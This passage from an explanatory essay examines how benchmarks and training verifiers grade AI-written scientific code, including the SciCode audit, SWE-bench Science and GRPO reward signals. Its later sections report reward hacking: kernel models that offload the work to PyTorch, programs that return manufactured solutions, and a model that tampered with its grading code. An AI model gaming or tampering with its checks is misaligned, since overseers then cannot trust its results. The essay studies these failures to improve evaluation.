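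Suppose that 10% of tasks contain a trap that leads every program to the same wrong value. On the other tasks, each program is right seven times out of nine (about 77.8%), and the wrong answers never match. Each program is then right 70% of the time overall, as before. The shared answer is right 84% of the time when two programs agree, but only 72% when five all agree and 42% when ten all agree. Adding programs makes unanimity rarer on ordinary tasks, but the programs still always agree on tasks with a trap, so those tasks account for a growing share of unanimous answers.

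Real tasks vary in difficulty, and easy ones that every program gets right would weaken this effect. A majority vote would also do better than requiring unanimity, because its accuracy would approach 90% as the number of programs grew. But it could never exceed 90%, and training a model to match the majority answer would reinforce the mistake in the remaining 10% of cases.

Programs that use different methods are more likely to expose a trap than additional programs that use the same method. A second river program that tracked individual parcels of water, instead of updating concentrations on a grid, would not share the upwind scheme's artificial spreading, so the two peaks would differ. The developer would probably have to name the method, since the request for unconventional solutions achieved so little. But if the task description left out a chemical reaction that breaks the pollutant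 down, both programs would leave it out too.

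## How do benchmarks grade scientific code, and how reliable are their answer keys?

A benchmark's grader will reject correct code if the reference program contains an easily made mistake, or if it uses one of several acceptable methods and the problem doesn't specify which. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or a faulty answer key. Low scores on the best-known benchmark for scientific code mostly reflected flaws in the benchmark.

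### Four sources of answers

Many benchmarks take their answers from an expert's program. SciCode, released in 2024, has 80 problems based on scientists' own research scripts. MMSciCode has 624 tasks in which a model writes a function based on a paper. Similarly, Q-SAGE compares quantum programs with a conventional solver. These answer keys can test whether a model can carry out a specified method, but not whether the expert chose a good one. A model that chooses a different method often fails.

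Other benchmarks take their tasks from software projects whose maintainers have already fixed a fault. The builder gives the agent the code from before the fix and tests the agent's repair. AInsteinBench has 244 tasks from six scientific repositories, and *SWE-bench Science* has 119 from 98. These tasks involve large, messy programs that scientists use. However, someone usually has to notice a fault before it can become a task, so silent errors that nobody has caught are mostly missing.

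A published result can also serve as the answer key. AutoMat does this with 85 tasks about reproducing findings in computational materials science, as did the study of 48 social-science papers described earlier. This approach tests the whole process from data to conclusion. But when the agent's number differs from the paper's, the grader can't tell which is wrong. The paper may also have been in the model's training data.

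The last source is a synthetic world, in which the builder chooses the truth and generates data from it. A builder could decide that a bracket coating lowers the peak temperature by 3 °C, simulate ten noisy measurements and ask for the effect. This is the only source whose truth is certain, but a correct analysis of the ten measurements may well return 2.1 or 3.8 °C. The grader therefore has to average over many simulated datasets or compare the answer with a correct analysis of the same ten measurements. A synthetic world also contains only the complications its builder thought of, so if the builder never simulates a loose sensor, the benchmark can't test whether an agent would notice one.

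### One SciCode problem, from prompt to tolerance check

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) splits its 80 main problems into 338 subproblems, each a Python function that later steps can use. At least two scientists from the relevant field checked every problem, and a scientist from another field looked for missing information. GPT-4 then attempted the problems, and the scientists used its mistakes to revise the tests.

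One problem concerns the Haldane model, which describes electrons moving through a honeycomb-shaped sheet of atoms and features in the work behind the 2016 Nobel Prize in Physics. It has three steps:

1. Write a function that takes an electron's momentum and five settings, and returns a 2×2 matrix that determines the electron's possible energies.
2. Use this matrix to calculate the Chern number, a whole number that describes how the electron's quantum state twists over the full range of momenta.
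3. Repeat the calculation for a grid of values of two settings, $m/t_2$ and $\phi$, to produce a map of Chern numbers.

For the second step, the program divides the range of momenta into small squares of side $\delta$. It calculates the twist $F$ around each square and adds up the results:

$$c = \frac{1}{2\pi i}\sum_{l} F(\mathbf{k}_l)$$

The benchmark can supply the formulas as background notes or leave the model to recall them.

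The grader then runs the model's function on chosen inputs. One example uses $\delta = 2\pi/30$ and 40 values of each setting, which gives a map of 1,600 Chern numbers. The grader compares the output with stored results from the scientists' program. Many SciCode tests do this with `allclose`, a function in the NumPy library. By default, it accepts an output $y$ for a reference value $r$ if

$$|y-r| \le 10^{-8} + 10^{-5}\,|r|$$

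The scientists also supplied checks based on physics. In the limiting case where $m$ is zero, the Chern number should be 1 for positive $\phi$ and −1 for negative $\phi$. Changing another setting, $t_1$, should leave the map unchanged, which is a metamorphic relation.

*SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) audited SciCode's test problems and found four faults in this one. The model has two energy bands with opposite Chern numbers, and the prompt didn't specify which to use. A program that used a different band from the answer key would get the sign of every nonzero value wrong. The prompt also didn't specify which setting belonged in the map's rows and which in its columns.

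The remaining two faults concern tolerance. The momenta fill a rectangle that is exactly 20 squares high but about 17.3 squares wide when $\delta = 2\pi/30$. A program has to stop short of the edge or overshoot it, so the sum is close to a whole number but not exact. If a correct program returned 0.998 and the stored value were 1.003, `allclose` would reject the program even though both values round to 1. Near the boundaries between regions of the map, two valid ways of dividing up the momenta can give sums that round to different whole numbers. The original test required the entire map to match, so a program failed if a single point disagreed.

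### SciCode scores before the audit

When Tian and colleagues tested ten models in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 26.0% of subproblems and 4.6% of main problems (three of 65) without background notes and while building on its own earlier answers. With the notes, those figures rose to 35.4% and 12.3%.

The company Artificial Analysis now runs SciCode on new models. Hu and colleagues report that on its leaderboard on 21 July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 each scored 59%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56%. These scores measure the share of subproblems solved, according to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes them, so the comparable figures from 2024 are 26.0% and 35.4%, not 4.6%.

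GPT-5.6 Sol scored the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and the top four models on the leaderboard were within two points of one another. Either progress in scientific coding had stalled, or something in the benchmark was limiting every model's score.

### What the audit found

In the audit, one expert went through each problem, ran the reference program against its own tests and proposed corrections. A second expert then tried to refute each correction. They found 263 defects. One was a problem with no unique answer, which they removed. Of the other 262, 192 could make the grader reject a correct solution, and these affected 58 of the 64 remaining problems. Only eight defects made a test too lenient.

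Identifying 177 of the defects required knowledge of physics or mathematics:

| Type of scientific defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convention left open | 77 | Which energy band to use in the Haldane model |
| Wrong formula or reference result | 33 | A two-glass lens in which both pieces were the same glass |
| Grading tied to one random sequence or exact procedure | 22 | A simulation that had to reproduce particular random draws |
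| Test input that fails to separate right from wrong | 14 | Rotations so simple that wrong formulas give the right result |
| Tolerance too tight | 13 | A Chern number that had to match to five digits |
| Prompt and reference in conflict | 9 | A filter that should exclude its boundary but included it |
| Reference result that no valid method reproduces | 9 | An iterative calculation stopped before it settled |

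The other 85 were simpler. For example, one prompt had lost the digits of Planck's constant and contained only "times $10^{-34}$".

Software updates had also made parts of the answer key outdated. Five sets of reference results changed when the auditors reran the same reference code with modern libraries. On four of these five subproblems, all four models that the auditors examined in detail went from failing to passing under the updated results.

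SciCode's scoring magnifies errors in the answer key because a main problem counts as solved only if all its graded steps pass, and problems average about 4.5 such steps. With a perfect key, a model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently, would solve about 79% of problems. If the key wrongly rejected one step in every problem, the same model would score zero.

Hu and colleagues ran twelve models on the original and corrected versions, with background notes in both cases. Seven of them appear below.

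| Model | Subproblems, original | Subproblems, corrected | Main problems, original | Main problems, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5% | 97.2% | 17.2% | 87.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
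| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% | 15.6% | 70.3% |

The corrections changed the ranking as well as the scores. Kimi K3 ranked first of the twelve models on the original subproblem score but tenth on the corrected score. Most of these scores come from a single run, so small differences between models mean little.

### Did the corrections make SciCode easier?

Corrected prompts could raise scores simply by giving models more help. To separate this effect from that of better grading, the auditors used the corrected tests to regrade programs that models had written for the original prompts. GPT-5.5's passes rose from 160 to 200 of 287 subproblems. When the model wrote new programs from the corrected prompts, it passed 273. Better grading alone therefore accounted for 35% of its improvement, and for 20% to 27% of the improvement in three other models.

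Most of the improvement thus came from the rewritten prompts, along with some luck from the fresh attempts. Still, the original failures weren't necessarily deserved. Where a prompt had left a convention open, the auditors often specified one instead of accepting both, so a program that had sensibly chosen the other failed again on regrading. The input or output formats of sixteen subproblems also changed, which made some old programs fail for no scientific reason.

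Hu and colleagues argue that the corrections did not reduce the scientific difficulty. This is easy to accept when a correction supplies a missing constant or sign, but harder for a few larger additions. The corrected version of one laser problem specifies the grid, the solver's starting guess, its stopping tolerance and formulas for two physical quantities. A physicist would consider some of these to be modelling choices. The corrected problem is a fairer test of the calculation, but it no longer tests whether a model can choose sensible settings.

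Removing the background notes restores part of that test. Without them, GPT-5.5 solved 65.6% of the corrected main problems, Claude Opus 4.8 57.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 51.6%. Some of the new failures were clearly model errors. In a finite element problem, all three models replaced the unusual equation in the prompt with the standard textbook version. In a problem about particles held by light, each model produced a different set of equations with a different mistake.

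The same team found the defects, wrote the corrections and checked them, so outside auditors might disagree with the team about which corrections are fair clarifications and which are hints. Using the auditors' judgments instead would probably still leave most of the 29 to 40 percentage point improvement in subproblem accuracy.

### How a tight tolerance rejects a better program

The heated bar from the discussion of manufactured solutions shows how an answer key can penalise accuracy. The exact temperature at the middle of the bar is 1, but the standard scheme gives 1.000804 with 32 grid cells. If a benchmark builder stores 1.000804 as the reference and compares other programs' results with it using `allclose`, which here allows a difference of about 0.00001, a program that returns the exact temperature will fail.

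| Program | Result | Difference from the key | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard scheme, 32 cells | 1.000804 | 0 | Pass |
| Standard scheme, 64 cells | 1.000201 | 0.000603 | Fail |
| Standard scheme, 320 cells | 1.000008 | 0.000796 | Fail |
| Exact solution | 1.000000 | 0.000804 | Fail |

The most accurate answer is the furthest from the answer key, so a program has to reproduce the key's error to pass. In practice, this means using the same method and grid as the reference solution.

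If $y^*$ is the true answer, then

$$|y-r| \le |y-y^*| + |r-y^*|$$

The tolerance has to allow for the error in the model's output plus the error in the reference. A builder who wants to accept any result within 0.001 of the truth, but whose reference is wrong by 0.0008, needs a tolerance of 0.0018. That tolerance would still catch the off-by-one boundary bug described earlier, which changes temperatures by up to 0.04 on an 80-cell grid, but it would miss a bug that shifts the result by 0.001. It is better to run the reference on a much finer grid, so that nearly all of the tolerance is available for the model's error.

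SciCode had real cases of this kind. One problem simulates electric and magnetic fields, but its prompt didn't specify many details of the time-stepping method. Other valid methods gave results that differed from the reference by about 1%, far more than the grader allowed. The auditors replaced the reference with a more accurate solution and set the tolerance to match the expected numerical error. In a problem about the helium atom, the reference program divided by the square of a tiny step, which magnified rounding errors in the last digits. The stored answer was in effect a product of those errors, so no independently written program could match it.

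Loosening the tolerance doesn't always help. A problem about laser beams required a Fourier method without specifying which of two variants to use, and at one point their results differed by about 17.5%. A tolerance wide enough for both would also accept many wrong answers, so the prompt had to name the variant.

A grader can sometimes check an answer's properties instead of comparing its numbers with a single reference. In one problem, the program had to transform data so that its components were uncorrelated and had equal variance. Any rotation of a correct answer is also correct, but the original grader accepted only one. The corrected grader tests the required properties directly, which makes it a partial check. In another problem, the auditors changed the grader to check whether the average energy was close enough to helium's known lowest energy, instead of requiring particular random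 numbers.

A tolerance can also be far too loose. One problem about light absorption had three reference values, two of them zero and the third about $10^{-27}$. Because `allclose` ignores differences below $10^{-8}$, a function that always returned zero passed every test.

### How SWE-bench Science grades repairs

SciCode tests short functions, but much scientific programming means changing existing software. The tasks in *SWE-bench Science* come from 20 scientific fields, and the code supplied for them averages about 80,600 lines. In one task, software for weather satellites must not mix metres with kilometres. In another, a program that estimates cyclone damage must place the wind correctly near the 180° meridian, where longitudes jump from positive to negative.

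Of the 119 tasks, 52 start from a known bug, 49 start from a scientific discrepancy whose cause the agent has to find, and 18 require the agent to connect parts of a program that don't yet work together. The agent receives a copy of the repository without its history, a description of the problem and some public tests. After it submits a repair, the grader runs hidden tests in a separate environment. These tests use other scales, boundary conditions and input orders.

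The benchmark's creators tested eight agents in August 2026:

| Model | Public tests, average score | Hidden tests, average score | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.64% | 75.11% | 47.90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100.00% | 73.16% | 42.02% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.32% | 75.57% | 40.34% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.32% | 66.34% | 35.29% |
| GLM-5.2 | 94.12% | 63.61% | 31.93% |
| Nex N2 | 93.28% | 61.89% | 24.37% |
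| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.32% | 61.41% | 23.53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.64% | 51.79% | 14.29% |

Claude Opus 5's public score of 96.64% is an average over tests, while its pass@1 of 47.90% is the share of tasks where the repair passes every hidden test. The gap between the two is therefore not the share of repairs that look right but are wrong. An agent that passed three of four hidden tests on every task would average 75% on those tests and have a pass@1 of zero.

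Opus 5's score fell about 22 points from the public test average to the hidden test average because the hidden tests were harder. It fell another 27 points from the hidden average to pass@1 because a single failed test fails the whole task. Some hidden test failures may also have been crashes on unusual inputs, and four of Opus 5's 62 failed attempts were problems with running the code or the evaluation. The gap between the public average and pass@1 is therefore not a direct measure of silent error.

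The public tests were still a poor guide to performance on the hidden tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed all the public tests, yet 69 of its 119 repairs failed at least one hidden test. Qwen3.5-397B had the same public score as Opus 5 but completed fewer than a third as many tasks.

### Four ways the repairs failed

The researchers assigned each failed repair to one of four scientific categories. Adding up their counts for all eight agents gives 639 failures:

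| Type of failure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete repair: fixes one part but not the others that depend on it | 211 | 33% |
| Missing knowledge: uses a wrong scientific definition or concept | 177 | 28% |
| Failure to generalise: handles the visible case but not others governed by the same principle | 153 | 24% |
| Surface repair: removes the symptom without finding the cause | 98 | 15% |

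A task about brain scans illustrates the first type. The software must correct the sign of several related signals, however the data enters the program. If an agent fixes only one file reader, users who load data another way will still get wrong results. The task requires careful engineering as much as scientific knowledge.

The mix of failures varied between agents. Opus 5 had only two surface repairs, while every other agent had between 12 and 15. Opus 5's largest category was missing knowledge, with 24 failures compared with 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The categories are hard to separate, because an agent that lacks a concept may well fix only the symptom, so the exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern.

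### Does supplying the science help?

If missing knowledge causes more than a quarter of the failures, providing it should help. *SWE-bench Science* tested this on 91 tasks with two agents. In one condition the agent received scientific principles, expected properties and suggestions about the cause, and in the other only the code, the symptoms and the basic definitions needed for the task.

| Result on 91 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
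|---|---|---|
| Solved without the extra information | 33 | 15 |
| Solved with it | 29 | 21 |
| Solved only without it | 12 | 3 |
| Solved only with it | 8 | 9 |

The information seemed to help the weaker agent and slightly hurt the stronger one. The researchers suggest that it sometimes supplied a constraint that was not in the code, but at other times led the agent to accept an explanation too early.

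Both results could be due to chance. If the information made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer tasks with the extra information, but its average score on the hidden tests rose slightly, from 73.23% to 74.06%. The experiment is stronger evidence that extra information doesn't reliably help than that it harms strong models.

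### Are scientific repositories harder than ordinary ones?

The best scores are much higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of ordinary software tasks, than on *SWE-bench Science*. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The best agent on *SWE-bench Science* scored 47.90%.

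Science is only one of several possible reasons for the difference:

- The two scores come from different models, running in different agent software with different computing budgets.
- The scientific benchmark's builders removed overly simple fixes and hid clues about where the fault was.
- Its hidden tests deliberately cover unusual cases, whereas those in SWE-Bench Pro come largely from the projects' own histories.
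- Models may have seen more of the ordinary projects, including the actual fixes, during training.
- Either benchmark may have faulty tests.

*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) shows that low scores on bug-repair tasks, and the way agents fail at them, are not peculiar to scientific code. It tested 15 agents on 200 tasks that required finding and repairing bugs in ordinary interactive software. The best agent passed 59.0%, and nine passed fewer than half. Nearly all the failures involved missing the target bug, while the agents almost never broke features that already worked. The pattern was similar on the scientific benchmark, where about 95% to 98% of the hidden tests that passed before a repair still passed afterwards.

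A fair comparison would give the same agents scientific and ordinary tasks of similar size, with equally strict hidden tests. The scores show that agents were still far from solving scientific repair tasks in August 2026, but without such a comparison we can't tell how much of the difficulty comes from the science.

### Faulty keys in other benchmarks

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for an older benchmark with known flaws. After an audit, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated them under human supervision and judged 200 to be broken, while software engineers counted 249 in a separate review.

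Some tests checked details that the prompt never mentioned, and some prompts contradicted their tests. In one task, the prompt's example began a line with one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would have failed. Other tests covered too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

If OpenAI's reviewers are right that between 27.4% and 34.1% of tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed some broken ones, amounting to at least 8% of the whole benchmark by the lower count and 14% by the higher. Wrong repairs may have passed weak tests, or the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original fix. Broken tasks can therefore inflate a score as well as lower it, whereas SciCode's defects almost all pushed scores in one direction.

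*BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for faults in two scientific benchmarks by comparing each task's instructions, reference program, grading script and software environment. It found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. Some made a task impossible, and others made the grader reject correct solutions. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12, although they and nine outside experts had already reviewed the tasks several times.

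Tu and colleagues argue that such oversights happen because an expert who has just solved a problem no longer notices the choices involved, and so leaves them out of the instructions. This fits the Haldane problem, whose author may have used the lower band without thinking of it as a decision. A second expert from the same field might not help, since that person would probably make the same choice by habit.

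The other benchmark, BIXBench, covers bioinformatics. Experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, fixing 24 issues. Five models working together identified 83.3% of these issues exactly, and an audit of the 50 tasks cost less than $15. The corresponding figure for ScienceAgentBench was 91.7%, but it is less informative because the same auditing process had discovered the 12 known defects.

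Showing the auditing model programs that agents had written also helped on ScienceAgentBench, where Claude Opus 4.6 identified 11 of the 12 defects exactly, up from ten without the programs. A flaw in a grading script may go unnoticed until the script rejects a correct answer because its rows are in a different order.

The models also reported many doubtful findings. When they worked from the task files alone, only 41% to 58% of their findings on the defective ScienceAgentBench tasks matched a confirmed defect, even counting partial matches. Someone who knows the field still has to decide which of the other findings are real defects.

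## Why does pass-or-fail feedback teach application code, and what breaks in science?

A faulty answer key gives a model the wrong score on a benchmark. It does more damage in training, because there the scores change the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common training algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). One step of GRPO shows why pass-or-fail tests work well for ordinary code and where they stop working.

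### One training step

Suppose the task is the date function, with its file of twenty test cases. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break a GRPO step into four parts:

1. The model writes a group of programs for the same task, say eight.
2. The verifier scores each program. Here, three pass every case and score 1, and five fail and score 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the program's advantage.
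4. The algorithm adjusts the model to make programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

For a program with score $r_i$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean score, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

| Group of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
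|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pass | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One passes | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| All pass | 1 | 0 | 0 | none fail |

The score doesn't show which lines of a program were right. GRPO gives every part of a program the same advantage, so a comment at the top gets as much credit as a correct leap-year rule. But the comment appears in both passing and failing programs, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel over many groups, while the correct rule becomes more likely because it appears mostly in passing programs.

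This takes many programs, and application code can supply them. Its tests run in under a second, and developers can collect enough tasks of medium difficulty that most groups contain both passes and failures.

### When all eight programs get the same score

Now suppose the model writes eight programs to solve a PDE. All eight run and return arrays of finite numbers in the right shape, but their errors are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4%, 7% and 10%. If the verifier only checks that a program runs and returns such an array, every program scores 1. The mean is also 1, so every advantage is zero, and the model doesn't learn to prefer the program with 0.1% error over the one with 10%.

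Checking whether a program runs is still useful early in training, when many programs crash. It stops helping once nearly all of them run and numerical errors become the main problem. Cai and colleagues found that a model trained on PDE solvers with only this kind of check had a pass@1 of 0.58, compared with 0.71 when the reward also measured accuracy.

The verifier could instead accept errors of up to 2%. Five of the eight programs would then pass and three would fail, which would restore the signal. But the verifier would give errors of 0.1% and 2% the same score, and the signal would disappear again once every program was within the tolerance. The verifier would also need a reference solution to calculate the errors.

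Groups in which every program fails are just as uninformative. If a model solves a task 1% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight will contain no correct program. *DAPO* (2025) discards groups in which all programs pass or all fail, and samples other tasks until the batch is full of mixed groups. This keeps the useful signal, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that generating the discarded attempts still uses compute.

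Another approach is to keep sampling the same task until the group has at least one pass and one fail. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts for a success rate $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

A model needs about 10 attempts on average to get one passing solution if its success rate is 10%, and about 100 if its success rate is 1%. If each test takes a second, testing 100 attempts takes less than two minutes. If each test is a one-hour simulation, it takes 100 hours of computing. Running the simulations in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computing time.

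### When the verifier accepts wrong programs

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 20 are right. The verifier accepts all 20, along with a quarter of the 80 wrong ones, which is another 20. Half of the programs it rewards are therefore wrong. This share depends on how hard the task is as well as how good the verifier is. With the same verifier, 83% of the rewarded programs would be wrong if only 5% of the programs were right, and 96% if only 1% were.

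It may seem that a model can't learn from rewards that are wrong half the time, but it can if the verifier's mistakes are random. Rad and colleagues show that the direction of learning then depends on

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

Here $J$ is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The mean score is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so an accepted program gets an advantage of +1.22 and a rejected one −0.82. A right program always gets +1.22, while a wrong one gets −0.31 on average, so training still favours right programs. Experiments broadly support this. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training models on programming tasks with randomly flipped test results, and flipping up to 15% of them did little harm.

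However, those experiments drew new random errors each time a task came up. A real test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. In the example, the 20 wrong programs that pass would always get an advantage of +1.22, the same as the right ones. Training would eliminate the 60 programs that fail. If the right programs and the wrong ones that pass became more common at the same rate, the model would end up scoring 100% but being right only half the time.

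Training could even eliminate the correct programs. In the theoretical model Rad and colleagues use, the most common of several correct approaches gradually crowds out the others. The same should apply to a wrong approach that the verifier always accepts, because the algorithm uses only the scores. If the 20 right programs are split evenly between four methods and the 20 wrong ones all make the same mistake, the wrong approach starts with 20 programs against five for each correct method, so it would crowd them out.

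*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested how persistent verifier errors affect training on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one experiment, the verifier accepted any answer within a fixed percentage of the correct one. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, and accuracy stalled well below the level reached with an exact verifier. This is the same problem as with the PDE solvers, except that here the reward stopped separating right answers from wrong ones because the model had learned to get within the accepted range.

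In a further test, the verifier accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the final results were worse, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The initial rate of false acceptance is therefore a poor predictor of how much a verifier harms training.

Using the exact verifier on just one step in ten mostly prevented the stall, so developers of scientific models may not need their most resource-intensive check at every step. But when the inexact verifier rewarded a habit that made answers worse, such as writing fake Python output, the researchers had to use the exact verifier on every second step to prevent a collapse.

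### Which weak tests do models exploit?

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of ordinary weak tests. MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version has about 105. Zhang trained one copy of a small model with the original tests as the reward and another with the extra tests, then used extra tests to grade both on new tasks.

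The weak tests inflated the training score by 8.37 percentage points, but the two copies were only 0.20 points apart on the new tasks. Zhang also examined 2,821 programs that the original tests had accepted and the extra tests had rejected. About 48% were definitely wrong, so the weak tests had rewarded many real bugs. However, the model was already writing such programs before training, and they did not become more common over 400 steps.

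Models that write GPU kernels have exploited tests in worse ways. A kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. In the usual test, the model has to write a new kernel in Triton, a language for writing kernels. The test then compares the output of the model's code with that of PyTorch, a machine-learning library that already contains fast versions of most operations. A model can pass by writing a kernel that only copies data and leaving the actual calculation to PyTorch.

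*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added checks for this, using fixed rules and a language model as a judge. The table shows the share of tasks for which each model produced at least one accepted program in ten attempts. AutoTriton is an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning, and TritonRL is the paper's own model, trained with these checks in its reward.

| Model | Single operations, usual test | With extra checks | Combined operations, usual test | With extra checks |
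|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no kernel training | 25% | 23% | 56% | 0% |
| AutoTriton | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |

On single operations, the gap between the two tests was 2 points for the untrained model but 30 for AutoTriton, which suggests that training reinforced the shortcut. On the harder tasks, even the untrained model relied completely on the shortcut. The extra checks in TritonRL's reward nearly eliminated the shortcut on single operations but not on combined ones. The judge can make mistakes, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

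The weak tests mattered much more for kernels than for MBPP because the flaw in the kernel tests was easier to exploit repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the damage depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the error. Handing the work to PyTorch passes the tests on task after task, so training can turn it into a habit, whereas a gap in the tests for one MBPP task is unlikely to help the model pass the next one.

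Some scientific checks have the more dangerous kind of gap, which the same trick can exploit on many tasks. A program that does nothing conserves heat exactly, so it would pass a conservation check on every heat problem in a training set. If conservation were the only reward, a model could easily learn to write such programs. Linghu and Wang caught programs that returned a manufactured solution without solving the equation, a trick that also works on many tasks.

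Models can also tamper with the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model with access to the code that graded it eventually tampered with that code in 99.9% of attempts, while solving only 1.2% of the tasks. But in another study, only two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. This research is weak evidence about how often the strongest current models would do the same, because most of it uses small models, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used models from the Qwen family.

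### Full-scale faults, scarce tasks and unstated choices

Developers can reduce the computation needed for training by testing simulations on small grids, but some faults appear only on large ones. In the heat-flow scheme for a thin bar, for example, each step multiplies a zigzag error by $1-4r$, and halving the grid spacing quadruples $r$. A program with a fixed time step might have $r = 0.2$ on the training grid, where the error quickly disappears. If an engineer later halves the spacing, $r$ rises to 0.8 and the factor becomes −2.2, so the error more than doubles in size at each step.

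A better program would calculate a safe time step from the grid spacing. If four of the eight programs in a group did this and the other four used the fixed step, all eight would pass on the small grid, so the model would get no signal about which approach was better.

Scientific tasks are also scarce. Egashira and colleagues could generate 50,000 arithmetic problems automatically, and Woo and colleagues started from about 11,000 kernel tasks, but SciCode's experts produced only 80 main problems, and *SWE-bench Science* has 119 tasks. Software can generate any number of problems with manufactured solutions, but a model trained on them learns to solve equations without learning which ones to choose.

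A small collection of training tasks is less useful if most of them are too hard for the model. When Woo and colleagues trained a model only on combined operations, it solved 16% of the combined tasks in the benchmark. Training only on single operations instead raised this to 23%. They suggest that successes on the combined tasks were too rare to provide a useful signal.

Unstated modelling choices cause a different problem. In the coating example, the outlier rule gives 1.4 °C and the notebook rule gives 4.8 °C. If the verifier accepts both, the model learns nothing about when to use each rule. If the answer key contains only 1.4 °C, training rewards the outlier rule every time, even in labs whose notebooks record a loose sensor, and the model may learn the benchmark builder's habit instead of how to choose between the rules.

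Verifiers can also reject right answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions. These mistakes are usually less harmful than accepting wrong answers, because the model can often learn to write answers in the form the checker accepts. For a simulation, though, the model could end up learning to copy the reference program's grid and its errors.

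### Does application code have the same problem?

Application code also has weak tests, resource-intensive tests and unstated requirements. Zhang's results come from simple Python functions. Gupta and Joshi also report an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repair tasks from real software projects. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests.

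Code that passes its tests can still be unready for use. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed all the tests written by the projects' developers 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one had a fault in its core functionality. The reviewers estimated that fixing a submission that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers had needed for a whole task.

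That study was small and covered one model, and its reviewers did not maintain the projects. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) reports a larger study, in which four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs from SWE-bench Verified without being told who had written them. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written repairs that the projects had already adopted, so METR adjusted for their strictness. Even after that adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests.

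Some of the rejected repairs didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but many were rejected only for poor style. The agents also got only one attempt, while a human developer would have a chance to respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

One of the three projects was scikit-learn, a machine-learning library that is much more mathematical than Sphinx, which generates documentation. If tests were a much worse guide for mathematical code, the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions should have been wider for scikit-learn. The gap was 18 percentage points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But scikit-learn's tests mostly have known answers, so this comparison is weak evidence about simulations whose answers nobody knows.

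### What developers can and can't fix with better tests

Much of the difference between application code and scientific code is therefore one of degree. Scientific tests tend to be slower and scarcer, and their looser tolerances let more wrong programs pass. More computing power and expert time would help with all three problems.

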